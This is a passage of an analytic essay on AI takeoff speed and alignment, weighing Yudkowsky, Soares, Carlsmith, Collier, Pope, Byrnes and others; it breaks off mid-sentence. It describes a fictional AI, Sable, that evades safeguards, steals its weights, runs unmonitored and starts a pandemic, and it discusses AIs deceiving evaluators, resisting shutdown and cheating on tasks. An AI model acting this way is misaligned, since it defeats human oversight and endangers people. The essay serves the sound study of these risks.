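One reader on the forum LessWrong tried to make the best case for ignoring superintelligence for now. In a slow takeoff, the reader suggested, there would be many small accidents, and lawsuits and regulation would push companies to make their AIs safer. People who wanted to help could invest their money today and pay for safety work later, when researchers would know more and each dollar would achieve more. Only the chance of foom would give the present generation a reason to worry. The reader was not sure this was right, but even if it is, somebody will have to do the safety work eventually, so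 the argument is about how urgent alignment work is rather than whether it is useful at all.

Carlsmith quotes a similar argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who said in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. Garfinkel's claim is explicitly conditional on the problem being real. Gradual progress would help people find out whether it is, but does not make it less likely to be real.

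### One theory of intelligence behind both opinions

A theory of how intelligence works can also suggest answers to both questions. If intelligence is mainly a compact, general method for finding plans that achieve a goal, AI might improve slowly for years and then jump in ability when somebody supplies the last missing piece. The method would also work for almost any goal, so nothing about it would make an AI care about people. Yudkowsky's early writing fits this picture fairly well.

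If intelligence is instead a large collection of skills and knowledge, most of it learned from human culture, then AI would improve piece by piece and might pick up human values along with the rest. Hanson agreed that AI would improve this way, but he did not expect values to stay the same.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI traced the disagreement about discontinuity to such ideas. He drew a comparison, which Martin quotes and Bensinger himself called an unfair caricature, with two people in the early twentieth century arguing about how powerful a nuclear bomb would be before either understands the physics. One imagines a better kind of TNT and the other a small Sun, so they naturally disagree about how much of an improvement the bomb would be.

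Martin looked for a case where the two sides would disagree. He imagined an AI that perceives well, understands language, accumulates knowledge and discovers new kinds of action, but is poor at managing its own thinking. He guessed that Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable compared with an AI that was good at all five, and that MIRI would expect it to be much less capable. If MIRI is right, fixing that one weakness would produce a jump in capability. Martin intuitively expected the incomplete AI to fall somewhere between current AI and very advanced AI, though he did not know how seriously to take this intuition.

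Goertzel, for example, has a theory that leads the other way on both questions. In the 2012 dialogue, he and Muehlhauser discussed a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal, however capable it was. Goertzel suspected that it could not exist. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he thought a highly intelligent system would run partly on other processes, and its goals would drift away from such a stupid one as it interacted with the world. He also expected his own AI, OpenCog, to start out like a child and need people to teach it. A mind formed by long contact with the world would probably develop gradually, and on Goertzel's view it would probably also end up with sensible goals. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for the claim about goals, and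 pointed out that the institute had none for its side either.

These theories make some combinations of opinions more natural but don't rule out the others. A compact planning method could arrive suddenly and still serve good goals if its developers knew how to give it those goals. An AI that learned gradually from human culture could still pursue the wrong thing if its training rewarded the wrong thing, as happened with the boat-racing AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects both a sudden jump and ruthless goals from AI that learns as a brain does, but he needs separate steps in his theory to reach each conclusion.

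Some evidence against a jump would therefore also weaken the case for expecting alien goals. Evidence that intelligence has no compact core would weaken the case for a jump and one reason for expecting alien goals, but evidence that a shortage of computer chips will keep progress slow would weaken only the case for a jump.

### Did the argument change, or only the scenario?

By 2019 several people had noticed that those who worried about AI were giving different reasons than before. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, took Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the standard early case. Bostrom focused on alignment, assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive through a discontinuous jump, and concluded that existential catastrophe was likely. Adamczewski thought the conclusion depended on the jump in several ways. A jump could give one AI a decisive strategic advantage,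 and it would keep people from solving alignment by trial and error. It also made more plausible what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Without a jump, weaker AIs would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

Newer arguments kept only parts of this. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace no longer assumed the jump but still saw alignment as the source of the risk. They argued that if people deployed misaligned AIs throughout the economy, human values would gradually lose their influence over the future. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values, none of which requires misaligned AI. Adamczewski thought that these other risks were rarely existential, and that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones.

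One commenter on his essay described the change as a shift in which gap matters. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable AI and the next most capable, while Christiano and Grace's argument depends on the gap between AIs and people. A world with many evenly matched AIs is therefore reassuring only if one fears the first gap.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar claim on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. Martin replied that people had only become less confident in a discontinuity. He quoted Christiano as saying that nearly everyone working on alignment expected progress to be very fast by the time AI reached human level, and that they mainly disagreed about what would happen before then. Martin added that in Christiano's view, as in the old scenario, a superhuman AI that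 suddenly appeared in a world with no other AI would improve itself explosively.

Carlsmith answered Adamczewski in a footnote. He saw some of the shift, but thought the basic concern about powerful AI agents with bad goals had stayed much the same.

Martin and Carlsmith are right about the concern, but Adamczewski is right that the argument for a *likely* catastrophe changed. Martin imagines a world with no other AIs, whereas Christiano expects weaker AIs to have transformed the real world long before a superhuman one arrives. Without the jump, the argument needs another reason why people would not find and fix misalignment in those weaker systems. The commenter who described the two gaps suggested that early misalignment might be obvious but hard to fix, and that people might keep using an AI that was "aligned enough" to be useful. This is plausible, but it is a new premise that needs its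 own evidence.

Part of the shift may also have been only apparent. A second commenter pointed out that early writers worried about whether an AI's values would survive its changes to itself, which does not depend on sudden growth. The commenter added that the newer worry about arms races partly does, because countries race when they expect a sudden advantage. The same person suggested that people who feared misuse already existed in 2010 and had simply joined the community since. Another commenter thought that many of those who cited a jump had always considered it less than 50 per cent likely, but worth preparing for. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the researcher Richard Ngo also considered whether only the emphasis had changed, but doubted that any single explanation accounted for most of the shift.

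### Independence, influence and correlation

Takeoff speed and alignment are logically independent, which means no answer to one question contradicts any answer to the other. Ngo counted at least six serious arguments for working on AI safety. He thought a person could believe any one of them without the rest, though he admitted that they overlapped and that his way of dividing them was subjective.

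Takeoff speed and value alignment can affect each other even though they are logically independent. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that AIs of intermediate ability would probably give people more than one try at alignment. People might first align an AI about as capable as themselves, then try to preserve that alignment in its successors. Martin thinks that having weaker AIs supervise stronger ones could work even in a very quick takeoff if each step was small, but would probably fail across a large jump. Alignment work may also affect takeoff, since Nielsen believes that much of it speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

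Some invented numbers show how much such an influence can matter. Suppose that the chance of a large jump is 30 per cent, and that the first superintelligence has a 60 per cent chance of being misaligned if there is a jump and a 30 per cent chance if there is not. The overall chance of misalignment is then

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39

If somebody proves that there will be no jump, the chance falls from 39 to 30 per cent. That would be a reason to worry somewhat less about misalignment, but it would be wrong to stop worrying about it.

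Opinions about takeoff and alignment can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to how AI will behave. A commenter on Raemon's post observed that terms such as "short timelines" come to stand for a whole worldview, so people who adopt the term may adopt the rest. If ten people expect both a sudden jump and alien goals because they all accept the same theory of intelligence, their shared view is only as well supported as that theory.

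## Does gradual progress give developers more than one try?

Even people who don't expect a large jump may think that developers have to get alignment right the first time it counts. Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known version of this claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they predict that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. One of their reasons, quoted in Collier's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, is that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test."

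Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "first critical try". A try is critical when developers build an AI so powerful that they could not correct a failure to align it, because it would already have killed everyone or taken control. Yudkowsky accepted that developers can learn many things from weaker systems first. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he also said that alignment was not impossible for people with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He imagined that everyone could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything, and guessed that within a century they would know which ideas worked. He thought most of the danger came from having no such retries.

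### Does the claim need a jump?

Collier thinks gradual progress would let developers learn from earlier systems. She wrote that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She pointed out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff.

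In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid detected too late for more than one mission against it. Engineers can draw on a lot of existing knowledge about spacecraft, but they get only one launch. He likened weaker AIs to the easy enemies in a video game, which let a player build skill before the final boss. If a weak AGI tries to take over the world and fails, developers learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

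The asteroid comparison is imperfect because, as a commenter on a later essay by Yudkowsky pointed out, an asteroid mainly sets a deadline. With enough warning, people could send one mission, see what it did and send another. A shield close to the Earth would be a better example of a critical try, because nobody could tell whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Superintelligence resembles the shield only if a misaligned superintelligence could stop people from trying again.

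Collier doubted that developers would have only one chance to align a superintelligence, because she thought one with bad goals might be unable to take over. She expected a wide range of abilities at which AIs would outdo human experts but could not overthrow humanity single-handedly. In that range, developers could build a misaligned superintelligence, discover the fault and correct it.

Collier would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of disaster, but she objected that Yudkowsky and Soares claimed near-certainty. Harms conceded that they had not shown disaster to be certain, since nobody knows how good alignment science will be when someone first builds a superintelligence. Harms is right that practice is different from another try, but as Collier argues, having only one try does not mean developers will fail. They therefore disagree mostly about how much developers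 would learn from practice.

### How much can practice teach?

Having only one try is often harmless. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. Anyone who takes a sip is betting that the water contains no deadly poison and could not learn from being wrong, but the bet is very safe. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising under similar conditions with lower stakes. The argument for catastrophe is incomplete without a reason why such practice would not work for AI.

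In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) looked for that reason in earlier engineering failures. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 after years of planning, and it understood the physics very well. It lost contact with the probe eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve throughout the journey and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity.

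His other space probe example, Viking 1, shows how people can lose the ability to correct mistakes. Its engineers could update its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They could no longer reach the probe to undo the error.

Yudkowsky thinks AI poses a harder problem than either probe. Developers have to experiment on AIs that could not kill them to learn how to survive one that could, and an AI that reasons well will know which situation it is in. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars. A clever thief would return the ten dollars. This is his best argument, because it works even if the thief is no more intelligent the second time.

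In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objected that he could not see why there would be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to take over. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were assuming a sharp rise in intelligence past some threshold, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. But even without such a rise, there can be a break when an AI first has the opportunity to take over. Bensinger imagined a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows steadily, but testing the general's loyalty while a coup is hopeless reveals little about what he will do once it would succeed.

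But the general would not know exactly when that day had come. Carlsmith notes that any attempt at takeover has some probability of success, so developers may build a series of AIs, each a little more likely to succeed than the last. If some of these AIs would gamble on a 5 per cent chance, they would probably fail, and people would find out that they were misaligned. But people might not discover the misalignment until it was too late if all the AIs would wait for a 95 per cent chance. Developers learn much more from gradual progress if misaligned AIs are impatient or bad at hiding their intentions.

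Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, thought AIs might start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. MIRI's *The Problem* accepts that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators would do it badly, but warns that this leads some observers to dismiss the behaviour as harmless. MIRI also expects many alignment problems to appear only in AIs strong enough to be dangerous. Once an AI is powerful, it has a reason to resist any attempt to change its goals, so developers may lose the ability to correct it just when new problems appear.

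Part of the dispute is about what Yudkowsky claims. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often switches between two claims, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. In the comments on the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky's defenders said that he had always asked whether developers would learn *enough*. One compared his critics to someone who, when asked whether the month's painting sales will cover the rent, replies that selling paintings brings in money. Another commenter answered that this makes it a disagreement about quantities, which the essay does little to settle. That seems right, because the lost probes show that careful people can fail at projects with only one try, but not how often AI developers would fail.

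Yudkowsky's third example can also support the other side. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, to stop another German invasion, but in 1940 the German army went around it through the Ardennes forest and defeated France. France had only one try at defending itself, but a commenter pointed out that the German plan also had to work the first time. A misaligned AI might likewise get only one try at taking over, though the commenter doubted that a failed takeover attempt would lead people to prevent all later ones.

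### Does Sable make a jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story about an AI called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets round its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and runs a copy of itself that nobody is monitoring. It gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and later improves itself into a true superintelligence. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept Sable from improving itself very much until it had already defeated humanity, so that the story would not rely on an intelligence explosion. The story is therefore a good test of whether their argument works without a sudden jump in capability.

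Collier thought they couldn't. Early in the story, engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and "a new sort of mind begins to think." Sable realises that it can change its own weights to gain new skills. It finds a way round the training meant to stop it from escaping, and its thoughts drift into something like a new language that its overseers can't read. Collier pointed out that no earlier AI in the story could deliberately make itself more capable during training.

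Another commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* thought Collier was exaggerating. Earlier versions of Sable had already thought about how to avoid retraining, and had fallen into traps that Galvanic set to catch AIs trying to escape. Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had designed Sable's ability to reason in a form other than human language. Three technical advances separated Sable from its predecessors, and the commenter found three of similar size between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5: the use of tools such as web search, training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and large amounts of training data written by other AIs. Bensinger said that the sixteen-hour run and Sable's improvement on new kinds of task were based on the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model.

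A third person in the discussion thought Collier's point still held after these corrections. When Sable's thoughts drift into the new language, it becomes more capable and, at the same time, the tools for monitoring it stop working. This could happen without a large gain in ability. For example, an overseer with no sense of humour who supervises a completely earnest AI will misunderstand the AI if it starts using sarcasm, even though it is hardly more intelligent than before.

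The important jump in the story is therefore in how well people can monitor Sable. Its abilities may rise no more than those of some real models have. A sudden change in monitoring could happen in a gradual takeoff, but the story does not show that it is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares call the safeguards "clever tricks" and expect Sable's "deep capabilities" to defeat them. Collier objected that they settle the matter by their choice of adjectives, and asked how anyone could tell a shallow safeguard from a deep one.

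Kraus objected instead that the rest of the world hardly changes. Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt Sable without question, and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies that notice Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years, yet nobody suspects an AI. Kraus found this implausible in a world that already has other AIs with Sable's abilities. Cheaper models could be checking Sable's messages and memory for signs of a plot, and laboratories could have tightened their security.

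This criticism matters more for gradual progress than the argument about Sable's abilities does, because a gradual takeoff gives everyone else time to adapt. Bensinger was less hopeful that they would use that time. He recalled that people had spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, and then companies connected their most capable AIs to the internet as quickly as they could.

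### Can each generation help align the next?

William MacAskill thought that the book skipped the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In a review posted on Twitter, he said that people could work up to aligning a strong superintelligence in steps. They could first align an AI slightly below AGI, then use its help to align an AGI, then use both to align something a little better. At each step they would have more AI labour for research and a clearer idea of what the first superintelligence would be like. He disagreed with Yudkowsky, whose view is that gradual progress is worth little because there is still a first critical try at the end.

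Bensinger replied that people and weak AIs together would make almost no progress on alignment if companies kept racing. He expected an AI working on the problem to admit that it was stumped, realise that helping was against its interests, give confident wrong answers, or visibly get nowhere. He compared a slow takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. But this comparison leaves out any chance to change course, which is what MacAskill wanted the time for.

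Bensinger had also thought MacAskill was much less worried about the danger than he actually was. MacAskill clarified that he put the risk from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, expected AI research to speed up enormously, and wanted society to have the option of slowing it down. He then asked how, if today's alignment work is merely insufficient, anyone can be confident that it will stay insufficient after AIs have helped with it and people have gained extra time. Bensinger's four outcomes leave this question open.

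Kraus describes two reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give, in their book and its online supplement, for not relying on AI to solve alignment. They argue that an AI able to discover how to align a superintelligence would be too intelligent to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus found it hard to rule out an AI capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

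The second reason matters more. If people can check an alignment method more easily than they can invent one, they can get useful work out of an AI that they don't fully trust, much as a computer can check a long proof that no person could have written. If checking isn't easier, adding generations to MacAskill's chain doesn't make it safer, because a fault in one generation may pass into the next, and a misaligned AI could put it there on purpose, as Ord feared.

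### What if no single system is decisive?

Another commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* rejected the idea that people would have to align any special AI on their first try. The commenter expected many AIs to take over responsibilities little by little, and compared them to genetically engineered people. If each generation were slightly more able than the last, they would gradually gain more of the wealth and the important jobs, and nobody could point to the moment when someone built "the superhuman". Each AI release could be imperfect, because developers would see what went wrong and correct it in the next one.

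As evidence, the commenter cited Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that became hostile towards a journalist in 2023. Developers learned from the case, and Collier notes that such open hostility is now extremely rare. But a participant in the same discussion pointed out that several later models, including o3, cheated badly on some tasks. Their makers knew about the problem before release, could not solve it quickly enough and released the models anyway. Companies can therefore get another try and still not use it to fix a known problem.

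One reply to the commenter was that a critical try is defined by a loss of control, whatever the AI's level of ability. There is one only if people at some point can't contain a failure, even if nobody can say which release caused it. Another reply was that "the date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over", because people may pass the point of no return much earlier.

The second respondent gave an example from the discussion. Others had argued against a ban on further AI development on the grounds that more than 10 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depended on AI. Far less had depended on it five years before. If this continues, stopping will become increasingly expensive, although no AI has seized anything. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made the related point that a process people could stop but never will can end as badly as one they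 can't stop. If people lose control in this way, there may be no visible failure to prompt a correction.

Carlsmith's essay helps here because it does not assume a single decisive system. He distinguishes four situations in which AIs would be able to disempower everyone, and each has its own first critical try:

| What the AIs could do | Can people avoid getting into this situation? |
|---|---|
| One AI could take over without the help of any other. | Plausibly, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough compared with each AI. |
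| Several AIs could take over by coordinating. | This is harder, because people may need some AIs to keep others in check. Preventing the AIs from coordinating would help. |
| Several AIs could disempower people if they all sought power within a short time, without coordinating. | This is harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough. |
| Several AIs could disempower people if they all sought power over a long time, without coordinating. | This is easier than the short-term case, because people have time to deal with one AI before the next one acts. |

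The commenter's gradual, spread-out transition would avoid the situation in the first row, and Carlsmith thinks people should try to bring it about. It would not avoid the other situations. A company might need its own superintelligent AI to defend itself against a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise one that no person understands. AIs could then hold power collectively even if no single AI could do much alone.

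AIs might also all act at about the same time without agreeing to. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once, or that one AI's bid for power could encourage the rest. Calendar time matters a great deal in such cases. If one AI escapes from a laboratory six months before another, people may have regained full control before the second escape, but they probably won't have if the escapes are a few days apart.

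### An example with invented numbers

Some invented numbers show when gradual progress reduces the risk. Suppose that developers build several generations of AI. Let *p* be the chance that a generation is misaligned, and *q* the chance that people can't correct it if it is. Each generation then leads to catastrophe with probability *pq*. If the failures are independent and development continues after every success or correction, the total risk is

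1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>*q*<sub>*n*</sub>)

A single jump to superintelligence with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 1 gives a risk of 50 per cent. Now suppose instead that there are five generations. The first two are too weak to do lasting harm, so their *q* is 0, and it then rises to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. If developers learn enough to bring *p* down from 0.5 to 0.1 in equal steps, the last three generations carry risks of 3, 10 and 10 per cent. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 79 per cent, which leaves a total risk of 21 per cent. Other assumptions give very different results:

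| Case | *p* in each generation | *q* in each generation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 0.5 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| Lessons carry over every time | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 21 per cent |
| Lessons never carry over | 0.5 every time | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 64 per cent |
| Lessons carry over until the last generation | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 56 per cent |
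| Lessons never carry over, but most failures stay correctable | 0.5 every time | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 14 per cent |

Gradual progress helps in this example only if lessons carry over or failures stay correctable. Without either, it is worse than a single jump if failures are independent, because people face three dangerous generations instead of one. If the same fault is instead in all five generations or in none, the risk is 50 per cent, the same as for the single jump.

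Even imperfect lessons can be enough. If the two harmless generations teach developers enough to lower *p* from 0.5 to about 0.37 for the remaining three, the five generations are about as risky as the jump, and any further improvement makes the gradual path safer. But developers can learn only from failures they notice, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth worries most about hidden ones.

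Yudkowsky's view is close to the fourth case, in which developers succeed with one weak AI after another, but their methods fail on the first one that could win. Collier and MacAskill hope for something closer to the second. The commenter who expects no decisive system relies mainly on the fifth, in which people keep making mistakes but remain able to fix them. Experiments can partly answer whether alignment carries over to more capable AIs, and the results so far are mixed.

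Five generations may also be too few. Carlsmith notes that after one critical try there may be others, since developers can always build a more powerful AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay pointed out that the risk then has to fall quickly as well as steadily. Suppose successive generations carry independent risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first nine is one in ten, and it falls towards zero as more generations follow. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival stays above one half however many generations there are.

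## Do an AI's values survive a jump in its abilities?

Developers could align one weak AI after another and still find that their methods fail on the first AI strong enough to take over. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave the best-known reason to expect this in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but the properties that made it safe do not. If he is right, how takeoff happens affects both whether an AI has good goals and how long people have to correct bad ones.

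### The sharp left turn, step by step

Soares tells the story of an imaginary team called OpenMind:

1. OpenMind trains its AIs in many video games and simulations. They learn to pursue goals that the staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to leave the landscape in Minecraft intact. They also answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy.
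2. One AI becomes general enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Nobody has to train it for its most impressive feats, just as nobody had to breed rocket engineers for generations before the moon landing.
3. The thinking skills it learned in training still work. If OpenMind trained it not to assume that bad outcomes are unlikely, it keeps that habit, which is useful everywhere.
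4. Its willingness to be shut down disappears. The AI now understands that it can't achieve its goal once someone switches it off, so it tries to avoid this and deceives people where that helps.

Soares thinks skills and goals behave differently because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. He compares good thinking to a well that an AI slides into once it gets close enough. That AI could use its abilities for almost any goal, and he sees no similar pull towards the goals people want. Yudkowsky had made the same point in *AGI Ruin*, writing that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at a goal that produces good behaviour in every test and bad behaviour elsewhere.

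Suppose that two AIs always let people switch them off during training. One wants people to stay in control, while the other has never noticed an alternative. Both get a perfect score, but only the first will still cooperate after learning how to copy itself to another computer.

Soares says the turn does not require an AI to improve itself. He points out that humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, yet they far outperform other animals. He means intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. This differs from Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that an AI's values might change by accident while it rewrites itself, then become fixed.

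The turn does not depend on a particular speed either. Soares expects abilities to leap forward and alignment to fail "in the same stroke", but he does not say how long this would take. His explanation requires only that an AI gain options very different from those it had in training, whether that takes a week or ten years. Over ten years, alignment might fail gradually, and developers could notice the early failures if the AI did not hide them.

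A commenter on Soares's essay questioned whether an AI must develop dangerous goals at the same time as great ability. Before the industrial revolution, someone might have argued that because matter and energy are equivalent, people who could harness enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making matter takes far more energy than people can produce. Similarly, an AI might become superhuman at science long before it pursues goals consistently enough to resist shutdown, and developers could use it for alignment research in the meantime. Soares's argument gives a reason to expect both changes eventually, but not at the same time.

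### Does human evolution show that this happens?

Soares relies mainly on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more copies of their genes. The apes knew nothing about genes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their human descendants understand genes but did not adopt spreading them as a goal. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Human abilities extended to flying and space travel, but the behaviour natural selection favoured did not carry over to the modern world.

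Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks this analogy is useless for predicting AI. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, explains the human jump by two learning processes that run at very different speeds. Evolution adjusts a species' genes about once a generation. A brain learns throughout its life, and if it makes two small updates a second for twenty years, it makes

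2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

For most of history, nearly all of this learning was lost when the animal died. Then humans began to use culture to pass on what they had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, human abilities grew quickly because culture preserved a huge amount of learning that would otherwise have been lost, and human brains did not need to improve suddenly.

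AI training has no comparable reserve of computing power, because developers already put most of theirs into the model they plan to use. To repeat evolution's jump, they would have to give an inner learning process about a billion times as much computation as the process that designs it, and delete what it learned each time. Pope notes that one experimental method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in an inner loop, but other researchers later removed almost all of that loop and got about the same performance.

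Companies waste some computation by training each new model from scratch, but they would gain little by recovering it, because each model uses so much more than the last. If every model used ten times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest one.

Pope also rejects the lesson Soares draws about values. Soares treats humanity as a single system that evolution trained in one environment and then moved to another. Pope points out that each person's brain learns afresh, from its own rewards and experiences. A person who grows up with condoms and ice cream is the result of a new training run in a new environment. Nobody's brain learned to value genetic fitness and then lost that value when it became more capable.

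Some readers objected to Pope's account of culture. They noted that many animals teach their young what they have learned, and that beavers leave dams for the next generation. If evolution so easily finds ways to pass things on, they argued, it is odd that it left such an enormous potential gain unused. Pope replied that animals can pass on only a limited amount this way, so each generation gets about the same head start, while human culture can keep growing. Another commenter thought humans had made at least two jumps in ability, the second when enough people with modern minds came together, and suspected that general facts about intelligence explained both.

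Pope's argument removes most of the support that evolution gave to the idea of a similar jump in AI. He still thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AIs did AI research or if they collected and refined their own training data. He expects alignment to survive AI-run research fairly well. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent improvements in AI, and doesn't expect any of the improvements to ruin any of the methods. Developers might have to adjust a method for a new design, and tools that inspect an AI's internal workings might need more rebuilding. He is more worried about AIs that refine their own data, because a model gets its values mostly from its data, and repeated rounds of refinement could make those values strange.

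Researchers can pair an improvement from one list with an alignment method from the other and test whether the improvement weakens the method. But most of the improvements on Pope's list make training cheaper, larger or more stable. None of them suddenly gives an AI a large range of new options, the change that worries Soares.

### Learning that keeps going

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, but still expects a sharp left turn. Byrnes argues that Pope explained how people pass ideas on but not how they choose between them. Science needs people to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes thinks an AI that could generate, select and build on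 ideas by itself could go as far beyond what we know now as modern science has gone beyond the knowledge of ancient Egypt.

In early 2025 he thought no publicly available AI could do this to a significant degree. AIs could teach themselves chess or formal mathematics, where a computer can check every result, but a computer can't check results that way in running a business or doing philosophy. A language model could notice a mistake during a conversation, but it could not permanently correct its knowledge as a person does. One critic accepted that AIs were bad at this kind of learning but saw no reason to expect them to improve at it more suddenly than at anything else.

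Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a brain that learns, a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and other sensible drives. She tests them in Africa, where they behave much as she hoped, and then leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, they are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video game worlds and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Their drives have not changed, but they have created options that she never considered.

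Ev chooses the drives directly, as the developers of an AI might, so the story does not depend on evolution's two learning processes. The story also shows how values that work well in testing can have unexpected results later, even if the drives behind them don't change.

Whether Ev should be disappointed is less clear. Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell argue that evolution's "alignment" partly held, because humans have not gone extinct and most still want children. Byrnes answers that this depends on what Ev wanted, which the story doesn't specify. He cares more that she was surprised, because AI developers might be just as surprised, and by something less pleasant.

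Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge predict the opposite, that alignment will generalise further than capabilities. People usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that learned his preferences could apply this one to biology that nobody understands yet, and could ask him whenever it was unsure.

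Byrnes thinks the two predictions assume different amounts of supervision. If people take part in each discovery, they can give feedback on the new options it creates. Ev, by contrast, was away for 100,000 years. An AI that works alone for months may develop ideas its supervisors can't follow and come to understand its own goals differently. He doesn't think good motives are certain to fail in such an AI, but he knows of no precedent that shows whether they would last.

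Speed matters here because it affects how well people can keep up. Byrnes would bet that the transition to self-directed learning will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, but his argument about values applies "however 'sharply'" the new abilities arise. An AI could change as much over ten years as one that learns the same amount in a month. People would have more time to question the slower AI, which would help if they used that time and the AI answered honestly.

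### One new design, two conclusions

In a pair of essays, Byrnes derives both a sudden takeoff and difficult alignment from a single prediction about how people will build AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that researchers will eventually replace them with "brain-like AGI", which learns the way a brain does. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning method. A fairly small genome holds the instructions for the whole brain, yet that one design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

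Byrnes expects the new design to seem useless for a long time and then to improve very suddenly. He guesses that once it does anything impressive, researchers will need between zero and 30 person-years of work, over no more than two years, to reach superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* assumed millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes also thinks that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI.

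Language models reached useful abilities quickly by imitating human writing. An AI that learns from its own experience would have to develop its abilities without that help, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess. Byrnes argues that whatever could stop such an AI at human level would probably have stopped it earlier, so an AI that reached human level would soon surpass it.

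He explains the difference from other fast scenarios with a formula of Bostrom's:

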